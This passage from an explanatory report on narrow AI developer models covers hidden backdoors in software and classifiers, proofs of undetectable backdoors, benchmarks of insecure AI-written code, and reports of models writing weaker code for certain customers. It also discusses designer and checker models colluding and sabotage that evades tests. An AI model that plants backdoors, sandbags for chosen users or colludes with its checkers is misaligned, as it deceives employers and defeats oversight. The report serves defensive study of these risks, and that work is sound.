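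Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors or very large ones. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a prediction for its consequences. Both expectations are plausible, but they rest on argument because the paper sets out requirements for the predictor, not a finished design. The result also doesn't cover the added code that would turn predictions into programs, or harms that need only one modest misjudgement, which might include overlooking a single backdoor.

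### Rival designers and critics

Employers could also use several designers to check one another. Ngo, summarising Drexler, notes that the agents within a system of services can compete with and criticise each other. An employer could have models from two AI companies write the payroll program separately, run both programs on the same timesheets and investigate any difference. One model could not alter someone's wages unnoticed unless the other made the same change. The comparison wouldn't reveal a program that calculated the right wages but also copied the staff list.

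Yudkowsky objects that sufficiently intelligent designers and checkers would cooperate at people's expense, and Bengio and colleagues warn that even narrow AI systems could collude. The main version of Yudkowsky's objection requires a checker that can verify the designer's commitments by reasoning about its code, which he says a human-level intelligence could not do. Even without collusion, shared blind spots could lead both payroll programs to calculate the same wrong wages.

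### Harm without a misaligned designer

Developer models could cause harm even if they have no unintended aims. They could make honest errors, which require no aim, foresight or deliberate shaping of the program. A third party could also tamper with a model so that it writes a backdoor. The third party then supplies the aim and often the foresight, and the model may have no aims of its own. In both cases, harm occurs only if people miss the flaw and use the program somewhere important.

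A designer with no aims of its own could still cause harm through error or other people's tampering. Karnofsky's ideal tool could still misinterpret a question. Gwern warns that a system trained on experts' routine work may have had no examples of the catastrophic mistakes that experts avoid, and so may fail badly outside that routine. Bengio and colleagues' proof does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, data engineered to steer the predictor, or malicious instructions in its input.

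### Does narrowness make flaws easier to find?

Both sides can accept that tight permissions reduce the harm a flaw can do. It is harder to say whether restricting a system to a narrow task also makes a flaw easier to find when the designer is trying to hide it.

On the pessimistic view, restricting a system to a narrow task reduces only the risk of accidents. A narrow task allows thorough tests, but a designer that can foresee them will put its flaw somewhere they don't cover, so checks are about as likely to miss it as before. On the optimistic view, a narrow task makes unwanted behaviour easier to notice. An office assistant may have good reasons to contact an unfamiliar website, but a payroll program that does so is suspicious even if nobody wrote a test for that behaviour.

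In the hypothetical payroll example, better detection would reduce the expected loss as much as the bank's limit does only if the system's narrowness cut the chance of missing the backdoor from 90 percent to 2.25 percent. A smaller improvement would still help, because halving the chance of a miss halves the expected loss with or without the limit.

Researchers could test the two views by planting the same flaw in a narrow program and in a broad one of equal length, then comparing how often reviewers miss it. The answer probably also depends on the kind of artifact. Reviewers can check what each line of a short payroll program is for and delete any line that serves no good purpose, but they can't do that with the weights of an X-ray classifier, however narrow its job.

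## Can a narrow system contain functions its users do not know about?

Yes, people hid functions in narrow products decades before general models wrote any software. The best-known cases involve a compiler, a car's engine software and a random-number generator. Each had one bounded job, and the danger came from how it did that job.

### Hidden functions that people built

A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into machine code that a computer can run. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) described a compiler he had altered. Whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a password that let him log in as any user. It also made the same changes to any new compiler people built with it, so the flaw survived after Thompson had removed all trace of it from the source code. A programmer could read every line of source code for both the login program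 and the compiler, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a computer that Thompson could enter.

Thompson concluded that nobody can trust code they did not entirely write themselves. Hardly anyone could write all their own code, and his demonstration supports only a weaker conclusion. The alterations were still in the machine code, so someone could look for them there or rebuild the compiler with unrelated tools and compare the results. But he did show that reading a program's source code cannot establish that the tools used to build it are trustworthy.

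Hidden functions that reviewing the code would miss are probably less of a concern for payroll software than for trained models. An employer's programmers will most likely use a common compiler that the developer model did not help build. Training a classifier is a bit like compiling a program, but the developer model may run the whole training process. Even if a hospital read the training code and checked every image, the weights its radiologists rely on could still contain hidden functions.

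Volkswagen's diesel cars show how a hidden function can go undetected in testing. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017), engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market in 2006, but realised they could not meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides and still make a car that enough people wanted. They wrote software to cheat the official test. Regulators ran that test on rollers, following a published sequence of speeds that the software recognised. The software kept the emissions controls fully on during the test and cut them back on the road, where cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of cars sold in the United States with such software at about 590,000.

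Researchers exposed the gap between test and road emissions in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen employees then spent more than 18 months offering regulators innocent explanations. The company also updated the software in existing cars to make it better at detecting tests, and told regulators that the update was meant to improve durability and emissions. Drexler's case for thoroughly testing narrow products assumes that they stay the same after release, but Volkswagen changed these cars after selling them.

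Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests for years because their software could tell a test from ordinary driving, which is easier when the test is published and always the same. A developer model that has read the payroll specification and the employer's tests is in much the same position as Volkswagen's engineers. Its case is worse because there may be no person who knows about a function it hides, whereas several people at Volkswagen knew about the software and could have reported it.

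Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers, poses a different problem, because anyone could read the whole algorithm. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made it a standard in 2006. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) explains that the method uses two fixed values, and that whoever generated them could have kept a secret number linking the two. That person could use one random number that a system had made public to predict every number the system generated afterwards, including those it used as encryption keys. No one has publicly shown a way to do this without the secret number.

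Two Microsoft researchers announced the problem in 2007. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret or ever would, and it kept the method in its standard. One of the standard's authors had asked in 2004 where one of the values came from. A colleague answered that it was essentially a public key made from some random private key. He added that the National Security Agency (NSA) had blocked another way of choosing the value that would have made it much harder for the designers to know the secret.

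In 2013 the *New York Times* reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Reuters then reported that the agency had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products. NIST dropped the method from its *Draft Special Publication 800-90A Revision 1* in 2014 and made the removal final the following year.

The evidence against the NSA is strong, but nobody has publicly produced the secret number. Cryptographers could show from the complete algorithm that such a number must exist, but not whether anyone knew it.

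An intruder can also replace a secret of this kind with a new one. Juniper Networks used Dual_EC_DRBG in equipment that encrypts companies' network traffic, but replaced one of the standard values with its own. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* traces how an intruder changed a few constants in Juniper's code, so that whoever had chosen the new value could decrypt the traffic. Juniper disclosed this in December 2015. Two years earlier it had said that its equipment contained a safeguard against such attacks, but flaws in the code had made the safeguard useless since 2008. Nobody outside knows whether anyone held the secret behind Juniper's original value, but the intruder did not need it because the design allowed another to be substituted.

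### A classifier from an untrusted trainer

All of these products were conventional software, which experts could take apart once they suspected something. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines how much a buyer can learn by checking a model that someone else trained.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The bank can easily measure the classifier's accuracy on applications the company has never seen. But the company might have planted a backdoor, so that a tiny change to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, always produces an approval. The company could then sell that change to applicants.

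Suppose first that the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions (black-box access). Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the company can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. No efficient test, meaning one whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows, will find even one application on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. The proof assumes only that there are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, called one-way functions. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

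If the bank has white-box access, meaning it receives every weight and all the training data, the proof covers far fewer models. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer whose features come from random numbers, with only the final layer learned from data. No efficient test can tell a backdoored network of this kind from one without a backdoor, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. For one type of these networks, the proof relies on a different problem that researchers also believe to be hard.

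Goldwasser and colleagues show that the company can plant the backdoor by controlling the random numbers used in training, even if it proves to the bank that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. The bank would also need assurance about the random numbers, which Dual_EC_DRBG suggests can be hard to get.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the white-box version with ordinary numerical software, and their statistical tests found no difference from clean models. Passing a few tests is much weaker evidence of undetectability than a proof about all efficient tests, but the work suggests that planting such a backdoor takes no special equipment.

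The white-box backdoor has weaknesses for the company. Anyone who sees a single altered application can learn to alter others, so the company could lose control of its secret as soon as it started selling. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that an outsider without the secret can efficiently find inputs that fool one of the two white-box versions at least as well. A bank using such a classifier would be seriously vulnerable even if its supplier were honest.

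### What "undetectable" means

The proofs in the 2022 paper concern *computational* undetectability, which means that a backdoored model differs from one without a backdoor, but finding the difference would take an infeasible amount of computing. Encryption protects a message in the same way, since someone who could try every key would eventually read it. An auditor might find the backdoor if the mathematical problem that the proofs assume is hard turned out to be easy, or if the auditor had unlimited computing power.

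*Statistical* undetectability does not depend on how much computing the auditor has. It means that honest and dishonest training produce almost the same range of models, with almost the same probabilities. Mathematicians measure the gap by the total variation distance, ε, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two processes give to any set of models. If a model is equally likely to have come from either process, then even an all-powerful auditor is limited:

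*chance of guessing correctly ≤ ½ + ε/2*

With ε at 0.02, the best possible auditor would be right 51 percent of the time, against 50 percent for a coin toss.

Bogdanov and colleagues proved that statistically undetectable backdoors exist in a large class of deep networks, even when the auditor sees every weight. The result applies to networks whose first layer is fixed and random and compresses the input, and whose later layers do not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. The inputs must also be whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values in a digital image. The backdoor is harder to detect when the first layer compresses more. If that layer turns n input values into m values, then ε, which limits how much an auditor can tell, is roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

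Unlike the backdoor in the loan example, this one lets whoever holds the secret take any input and produce a very different one that the network treats as nearly identical. That could cause a false match in a system that compares images, or hide a difference the system should have detected. The cryptographic assumptions are needed only to prove that other people cannot efficiently find such pairs.

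Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such pairs, although nobody knows where they are. A dishonest trainer's network looks almost exactly the same, but the trainer knows how to produce the pairs. This resembles Dual_EC_DRBG, where a secret number existed whether or not anyone had kept it. In both cases, an auditor could understand the system completely and still not know whether it was safe to use, because its safety depends on what its designer knows.

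### Could one detector catch every backdoor?

Many backdoors are much cruder than these, and detectors catch some of them. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a single detector could work against every attacker without knowing anything about the attack. In the paper's setting, an attacker replaces some of the training examples, and training then proceeds normally. The detector examines the finished model, together with some clean examples, and decides whether anyone tampered with the data.

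Researchers have proved a no-free-lunch theorem for backdoor detection. If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for any backdoor detector there is some combination of clean data and backdoor against which it does no better than guessing. This holds even if the detector sees all the training data and knows exactly how clean data are distributed.

When the number of possible examples is finite, a universal detector needs a training set of at least a certain size. For large numbers of possible examples, the bound is approximately

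*N ≥ √(β × K × ln(1/2α))*

where N is the number of training examples, K is the number of possible examples, α is the error rate that the user will accept, and β is how much the tampered data may overlap with the clean data.

Suppose there are a trillion possible examples (K = 10¹²), all equally likely in clean data, and an attacker draws every training example from a secret set containing one in a thousand of them (β = 0.001). Each example looks ordinary, so almost the only evidence available to a detector that does not know the secret set is that examples repeat more often than they should. Repeats are rare until the training set is fairly large. With α = 0.1, the formula gives a minimum of about 40,000 training examples.

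Real data usually allow far more possibilities than that, so a universal detector is feasible only for the smallest tables. Pichler and colleagues calculate that, with the same α and β, such a detector would need at least a billion examples for Adult, a standard table of census records, and more than 10³⁶⁹⁷ for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a backdoor for loan classifiers that defeats every efficient detector. Pichler and colleagues show only that every detector can be defeated by some backdoor, which a different detector might catch. They stress that detection can work in specific circumstances, and recommend that designers of detectors state their assumptions about the attacker. They also complain that almost all published defences were tested only on backdoored models, without reporting false alarm rates. A detector that flagged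 every model would get a perfect score on such a test.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show what a dishonest trainer, whether a company or a developer model, could do. They don't estimate how often this happens, and they aren't evidence that today's general models plant backdoors in the classifiers they train. In the risk formula, they are relevant to the chance that checks miss a flaw, but not to the chance that one is present.

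These results also do not cover every kind of model. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the 2022 paper left open whether white-box undetectability is possible for general models, and that one proposed backdoor for language models does not achieve it. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, another result from 2024 does apply to language models, but it depends on cryptographic machinery that is far too inefficient to use and that even the honest models must contain.

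The gap is narrowing for image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended computational undetectability to pre-trained classifiers of the kinds people use, including vision transformers. The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model with added random noise, so it does not show that the backdoored model is hard to distinguish from the original. The backdoored models also lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy. A hospital that knew its classifier's expected accuracy might well notice a loss at the top of that range.

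A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a way to neutralise some backdoors without finding them, though the method can fail if the trainer planned for it.

These backdoors also require someone who holds the secret to alter a loan application or an image after the classifier is in use. A developer model that trains a classifier in one afternoon and keeps no memory of it would have to pass the secret to a person or to another copy of itself. This is a significant obstacle that the company in the loan example does not face.

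Some triggers, such as a date or a pattern of driving, occur without anyone supplying them. But the more often such a trigger occurs, the more likely someone is to notice the result, as researchers did when they tested Volkswagen's cars on the road. Undetectable backdoors avoid this because their triggers almost never appear in normal data. A rarer trigger therefore lowers the chance of discovery, but it also lowers the chance of activation unless someone can supply the trigger at the right moment.

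### What narrowness limits

As long as the loan classifier can only approve or refuse loans, the most the bank can lose is the total it lends on the classifier's approval alone, and it can calculate that amount in advance. Like the cap on payroll payments, this limit holds even if nobody can detect the backdoor.

But the bank does not know when the classifier will go wrong, or for whom. Suppose the classifier handles 100,000 applications a year, and 50 applicants buy the secret change and receive $40,000 each that the bank should have refused them. The bank has made $2 million of bad loans, but the classifier's accuracy has fallen by only 0.05 percentage points. The bank would not detect those loans from a report of average accuracy. The same backdoor could in principle make the classifier refuse loans to chosen people, whose refusals would look routine.

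A narrow task makes this kind of flaw easier to find only if the task also has few possible inputs. If the loan form consisted of 20 yes-or-no questions, there would be 1,048,576 ways to fill it in. The bank could run the classifier on all of them and see every decision it would make, as long as those decisions depended on nothing else, such as the date. An X-ray classifier has an equally narrow task, but a greyscale image of a million pixels, each with 256 possible shades, can take 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms. Real loan applications fall somewhere between the two. The bank could reduce the number of possible inputs by dropping the applicant's name and rounding the amount to the nearest thousand dollars, which would leave a trainer fewer places to put a trigger.

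## How secure is the code general models write when nobody intends harm?

General models often write insecure code by accident, but estimates of how often vary widely. In one paper from October 2026, the best coding agent (a general model that can edit files and run programs) wrote code that worked and was secure on 25 percent of tasks. In another paper from the same month, an agent did so on 87 percent. Both figures can be right because the papers set very different tasks.

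### A test built from real vulnerabilities

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) starts from 150 real vulnerabilities. Of these, 115 came from public records, and security experts built the other 35 from flaws in their own companies' Java code. For each one, the team deleted the flawed code from the project and had an agent write it again from a description of what it should do. They deleted three different amounts, which gave 450 tasks. In the smallest version, the agent fills in one or more missing functions (a median of 94 lines). In the next it rewrites whole files (480 lines), and in the largest it rebuilds all or part of the project's source code (2,480 lines).

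The descriptions never mention security. Wu and colleagues wanted to imitate *vibe coding*, in which a person says what the software should do, checks that it works and rarely reads the code. When the agent finishes, hidden functional tests check whether the program works. Hidden security tests then attack the running program to check whether the old vulnerability has come back.

Many existing tests for these vulnerabilities were useless for this purpose because they only searched the code for certain words, so an agent could pass them by adding a comment. The experts rewrote these tests with help from an AI agent. They kept only security tests that the original vulnerable code failed and the repaired code passed.

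Six agents attempted each task once, without internet access. The last three columns give the share of working and secure solutions at each scope.

| Model | Working | Working and secure | Functions | Files | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 22.0% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 20.0% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 22.7% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
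| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.7% | 17.3% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 22.7% | 15.3% | 16.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 12.0% | 19.3% |

Claude Fable 5 produced 410 working solutions, but 297 of them (72 percent) failed the security tests. An employer who accepted any code that passed ordinary tests would have accepted all 297.

Every model produced fewer working programs on larger tasks, but the code was not consistently less secure. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose by more than ten points from functions to projects, while three other models' scores fell, partly because some of their code didn't work at all. Among the vulnerabilities where a model got all three versions working, five of the six scores rose and the sixth fell by one point. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model filling a small gap is led by the surrounding code to reproduce the original design, including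 its flaw, whereas a model that starts from a specification chooses its own design. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

Success at one scope was also a poor predictor of success at the others. The best model secured all three versions of a task for only 18 of the 150 vulnerabilities.

Several contributors to the paper work for Alibaba, some of them on the team that makes Qwen3.8-Max. That model also helped write the tests and task descriptions. Wu and colleagues see no sign that this gave it an advantage, since it ranked in the middle. Its rank isn't strong evidence either way, because nobody knows where it would have ranked on someone else's tests. Even a sizeable advantage for one model would not change the main result that all six scored low.

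### Which flaws models avoid

The models did best on memory safety, which means not reading or writing outside the memory set aside for some data. Averaged over all six models, 34 percent of attempts at those tasks produced code that worked and was secure. The rate was about 24 percent for both injection, where a program treats someone's input as commands, and mistakes in handling files. It was 19 percent for rebuilding data from untrusted files, 18 percent for access control and 15 percent for checking input. One of 144 attempts succeeded on tasks where the flaw would reveal private information, and three of 126 succeeded on tasks where an attacker could make a server fetch something it shouldn't.

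Wu and colleagues attribute this to what each defence requires. Some defences are part of writing code carefully. In one task, the code had to follow a chain of references in an image file, and the original version crashed if the chain was empty. Five of the six agents wrote code that stopped when there was nothing left to follow, a check that a careful programmer would include without thinking about attackers.

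Other defences depend on a rule that nobody has stated. Another task asked for code that fetches a file from an address the user supplies. All six agents wrote code that would open any file it had permission to read on the server. The repaired version opens only files in one folder. An agent could not work out that rule by coding carefully, because it depends on which files the server's owner is willing to show to strangers.

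An agent can test its code diligently and still leave it insecure, as Kimi-K3 did with a settings importer that reads an uploaded archive of settings files. Kimi-K3 wrote 33 checks of its own, found and fixed a problem with damaged archives, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but none of its checks tried a malicious file. It used the file-reading library's default mode, which lets an uploaded file create objects inside the program. All four attacks in the security tests succeeded, and they created files on the server or made it contact another address. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's safe mode and passed.

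Accidental vulnerabilities tend to survive testing for much the same reason that planted ones do. A vulnerability may appear only when the input is hostile, and ordinary tests rarely include hostile input. A bug that miscalculates wages, by contrast, shows up in an ordinary payroll run.

A second model could catch some of what the first one misses. On 198 of the 450 tasks, at least one of the six models wrote a secure solution, while Claude Fable 5 alone did so on 113. All six failed on the other 252, so choosing among their solutions could secure at most 198 tasks, and only if the secure solution were picked every time.

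### Why another test gives 87 percent

In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) ran Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 five times on each of 48 tasks from CWEval, a public benchmark of short programming tasks. The code worked in 94.2 percent of runs and was both working and secure in 86.7 percent, so about 8 percent of working solutions were insecure. The code for six tasks was insecure in all five runs.

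Sonnet 5.5 was not among the six models in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, but the choice of model probably explains little of the gap. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a small open model, scored 48.6 percent on all 119 CWEval tasks without any special help, nearly twice Claude Fable 5's score on the harder benchmark.

Differences between the tasks explain more. Wu and colleagues report that CWEval solutions average ten lines. For their own tasks, they deliberately chose public vulnerabilities with large repairs in large projects. Some CWEval tasks also nearly state the security rule. One asks for a function that redirects visitors only within a given website, which reveals what the model has to prevent. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, reviewers removed such hints.

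Taking tasks from public software may also lower scores. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 sometimes reproduced the original program from memory, including its vulnerability. That would be less likely with a new payroll program, which has no well-known original. Claude Fable 5 lost some further attempts because Anthropic's safety filter rejected them, a reason unrelated to how securely it writes code.

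Studies also differ in how they grade code. In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 105 C and C++ tasks in projects averaging 2,845 files. The best combination, SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct and secure solutions to 23.8 percent of them. To count, a solution had to match the original programmer's version on all the project's tests, resist an attack on the original vulnerability, and trigger no new warnings from a static analyser, which looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. Chen and colleagues label solutions that fail only this last check "suspicious", because analysers raise false alarms.

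False alarms can be very common. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked 89 alarms by hand for *RealSec-bench* and found that only 44.9 percent were genuine. They used a panel of language models to filter out most of the false alarms. The five models they tested, older ones such as GPT-4.1, wrote code that was both working and secure on fewer than 6 percent of tasks at the first try. Even the best model produced working code on only 16 percent, so most of those failures were programs that didn't work.

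### A vendor's yearly comparison

Veracode has run similar tests of AI-written code repeatedly since July 2025. It gives models ordinary programming requests with no security instructions, then checks the code for known kinds of security flaw. The repetition makes its figures useful, but Veracode sells tools for finding such flaws, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI-written code has many of them.

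Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in July, put the average security pass rate at 56 percent. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 11 new models, at 68 percent. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* that the average had started at 55 percent. Models built for coding did not write more secure code than general-purpose ones, according to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), so switching to a narrower developer model would not have helped.

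In October, Veracode (2026) reported that the average score had risen to 62 percent and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place at 73 percent. It called the 73 percent score a record and gave the previous high as 68 percent. But Veracode (2025) had reported 72 percent for GPT-5 Mini the previous November. Compared with that score, the best result rose by only one point in a year.

Vonk (2026) breaks down the October figures by type of flaw in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*. Pass rates barely moved from 87 percent for weak cryptography and 83 percent for SQL injection, where a user's text changes a command to a database. The rate for cross-site scripting, where a user's text runs as code in other visitors' browsers, rose from 15 to 18 percent. By elimination, nearly all the improvement came from the fourth type, log injection, where a user's text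 forges entries in a program's activity log. Vonk also points out that Veracode's announcements omit the number of tasks of each type, so a change of a few points is hard to interpret.

These results conflict with *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. Veracode's models did far better on SQL injection (84 percent) than on cross-site scripting (18 percent), while Wu and colleagues' models did worse on SQL injection (19 percent) than on cross-site scripting (32 percent). Wu and colleagues tested only eight SQL injection vulnerabilities and six cross-site scripting ones, and they also required the code to work, but neither fact explains the 65-point gap between the two studies on SQL injection. How often a model writes a given type of flaw seems to depend on the code it is writing.

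Older figures are even harder to compare. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues found that about 40 percent of GitHub Copilot's completions in security-relevant situations were vulnerable. At the time, Copilot completed snippets that a programmer had started, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

### From benchmarks to real programs

None of these benchmarks measures how likely a particular program is to contain a vulnerability, because every benchmark task includes an opportunity to create one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a payroll program has 40 independent routines, each with a one-in-20 chance of including such an opportunity. If the developer model leaves a flaw in 72 percent of those cases, as Claude Fable 5 did, the chance of at least one vulnerability is about 77 percent. At CWEval's 8 percent, it is about 15 percent. But if only one routine in 200 includes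 an opportunity, even the higher flaw rate gives 13.5 percent. The risk therefore depends as much on how often ordinary code includes these opportunities, which the benchmarks don't measure, as on how often models leave a flaw when they arise.

Field data avoid this problem. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who agreed to share logs of their work on public projects. In 41 percent of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the code that the developer kept, which is the study's definition of vibe coding. The researchers ran a static analyser on each project before and after every change. Vibe-coded changes introduced about 0.47 apparent vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code.

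That is roughly a fourfold difference, but it doesn't show that agents are four times worse than people at the same job. Developers may let an agent write everything for different kinds of software, or when they care less about the result. They may also read the code less closely. When people and agents wrote code together, the rate was about 1.2 times the rate for people alone. Human attention may account for much of the difference, or developers may collaborate with agents on different jobs. The analyser's false alarms add uncertainty, and developers who volunteer to log their sessions may not be typical.

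The most important missing evidence is a human baseline on the same tasks. *SecureVibeBench* cannot supply one, because Chen and colleagues rebuilt each task from the exact point where a person had introduced a vulnerability. The original programmers therefore scored zero out of 105, which makes an agent that scores 23.8 percent look excellent by comparison. We don't know how other programmers would have done. If a hundred had attempted each task, perhaps ten would have avoided the flaw, or perhaps 90. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* has the same selection problem.

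A fair comparison would give programmers the same task descriptions and tools as the models, without telling them that the hidden tests cover security. This would be expensive because some tasks involve thousands of lines of code. Without such a comparison, the evidence shows that AI-written code is often insecure, but not that it is less secure than the code an employer would otherwise have paid programmers to write.

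### What asking for security changes

The simplest remedy is to ask the model for secure code. Wu and colleagues retested four of the models in their study with one extra sentence that told them to make the code secure as well as functional. The share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7 to 46.2 percent for GPT-5.6-Sol, from 22.0 to 37.6 percent for Qwen3.8-Max and from 21.3 to 38.2 percent for GLM-5.3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only about one percentage point. The share of solutions that worked, secure or not, hardly changed.

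A gain that large from one sentence means the models could already avoid many of the flaws they had written. But the reminder did little to stop the code from revealing private information or fetching from forbidden addresses. It is a general reminder that security matters, and it doesn't specify which data are private or which addresses are off limits.

When Al Mamun and Uddin prompted Claude Code to write secure code on CWEval, the share of secure solutions rose from 87.1 to 91.2 percent, but the share of working solutions fell from 94.2 to 88.8 percent. The share that were both secure and working rose by only about one point, to 87.9 percent. Their own system, SecGent, reached 93.3 percent on the same measure. It looks up descriptions of weaknesses that are likely for the task, gives them to the model, and then tests and repairs the code. The tests mainly helped repair functions that security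 measures had broken, rather than find new vulnerabilities.

More detailed instructions can have the same drawback. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, gave coding models security requirements selected for each task from a manual he had written. On 59 short Python tasks, the share of solutions that passed every security test rose from 44 to 78 percent. The share that also passed every functional test rose from 20 to 31 percent, which could be due to chance. On 28 larger web applications, the share of working solutions that resisted every attack rose from 65 to 86 percent, but the number that were both correct and secure rose only from 17 to 18.

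Some of the lost functionality was arguably due to flaws in the benchmark. One application required passwords of at least eight characters, but the functional test used a five-character one. Another would not start because the secret key the benchmark supplied was too short. Many security engineers would prefer these stricter programs. Other programs had real bugs, including one that rejected every valid input.

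Training may work better than prompting. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared a more secure agent with a less secure one on tasks where both produced working code. The less secure agent was less than half as likely to plan and test for the relevant risk. The researchers then trained a model to plan and test for such risks. Its rate of secure, working solutions rose by 6.9 percentage points on one benchmark, and it improved at general coding. This supports the idea that planning and testing cause some of the difference in security, though the training also included examples of secure code.

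A narrow task is easier to specify, so an employer can often supply the rules that a general reminder about security leaves out, such as a rule that each employee may see only their own payslip. This helps only if the employer writes the rules down and someone tests that the program follows them.

### What an accidental flaw gives an attacker

One task in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* is to write a service that only connects storage to a server. The service builds a command from settings that users have saved, such as the storage's location. Four of the six agents wrote versions that treat those settings strictly as data. The versions by Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 passed every functional test, but in both, text in a setting could run as an extra command.

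An attacker who exploited that flaw could do anything the service's account allowed, which would normally include administrator actions because connecting storage requires those rights. The service's narrow purpose would offer no protection, as with the maintenance program that sorted logs. If payroll software had the same flaw in the part that reads timesheets, anyone who could submit a timesheet might be able to copy every employee's bank details and send payments up to the bank's $50,000 limit.

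Tight permissions are particularly useful because they protect against some of the flaws that models almost never avoid. The agents that wrote the file-fetching code did not restrict which files it could open, but an operator could run the code under an account with access to only one folder. Permissions do less to stop payroll software from revealing private information, because the software needs access to bank details to work.

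Frequent accidental vulnerabilities also make sabotage harder to recognise. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 0.1 percent chance that a developer model is planting flaws, and then finds a vulnerability that a saboteur would certainly have left. If honest models leave the same vulnerability 72 percent of the time, the chance of sabotage rises only to about 0.14 percent. If honest models left it 1 percent of the time, the chance would rise to about 9 percent. A flaw that appeared mainly in code for certain users would be stronger evidence of sabotage.

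## Do models write worse code for some users or after tampering?

Three companies have reported that Chinese models write less secure code when the prompt names certain customers, such as the US government or a group that Beijing opposes. The pattern is probably real in some models, though weaker than the headlines suggest. It could be sabotage, but ordinary training could also produce it without anyone planning it. Researchers have also shown that someone can deliberately corrupt a model with few resources.

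### Who the code is for

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks, each with 121 versions of the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request). The versions differed only in a phrase unrelated to the task, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". A second language model graded the code. Compared with a person's grades on 85 programs, the second model's grades were 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

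With no added phrase, 19 percent of the programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this eight-point increase as almost 50 percent. The model received each version of the prompt 250 times, so the percentages amount to roughly 48 and 68 vulnerable programs. With 120 phrases to compare against the baseline, we should expect one or two gaps that large by chance. But CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans), and a pattern across related topics is harder to attribute to chance.

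In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz reports that two researchers tried to reproduce this and failed. Their closest replication used 100 programs for each phrase, so it would miss an eight-point gap more than half the time. Their grader also marked 85 percent of the programs written without a trigger as vulnerable, which left little room for an increase. A larger test with a static analyser found no difference either. They warn that CrowdStrike left out many details and that they have no security background, so the failure is only modest evidence against the original result.

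In May 2026 Booz Allen, a large US defence contractor, tested four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6. According to its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), telling the models that they were working for the US government raised the vulnerability score by 130 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20 percent for MiniMax M2.5 and 5 percent for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The score stayed level for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18 percent for Claude. It combines several graders' results, so these percentages don't measure how many more programs attackers could break into.

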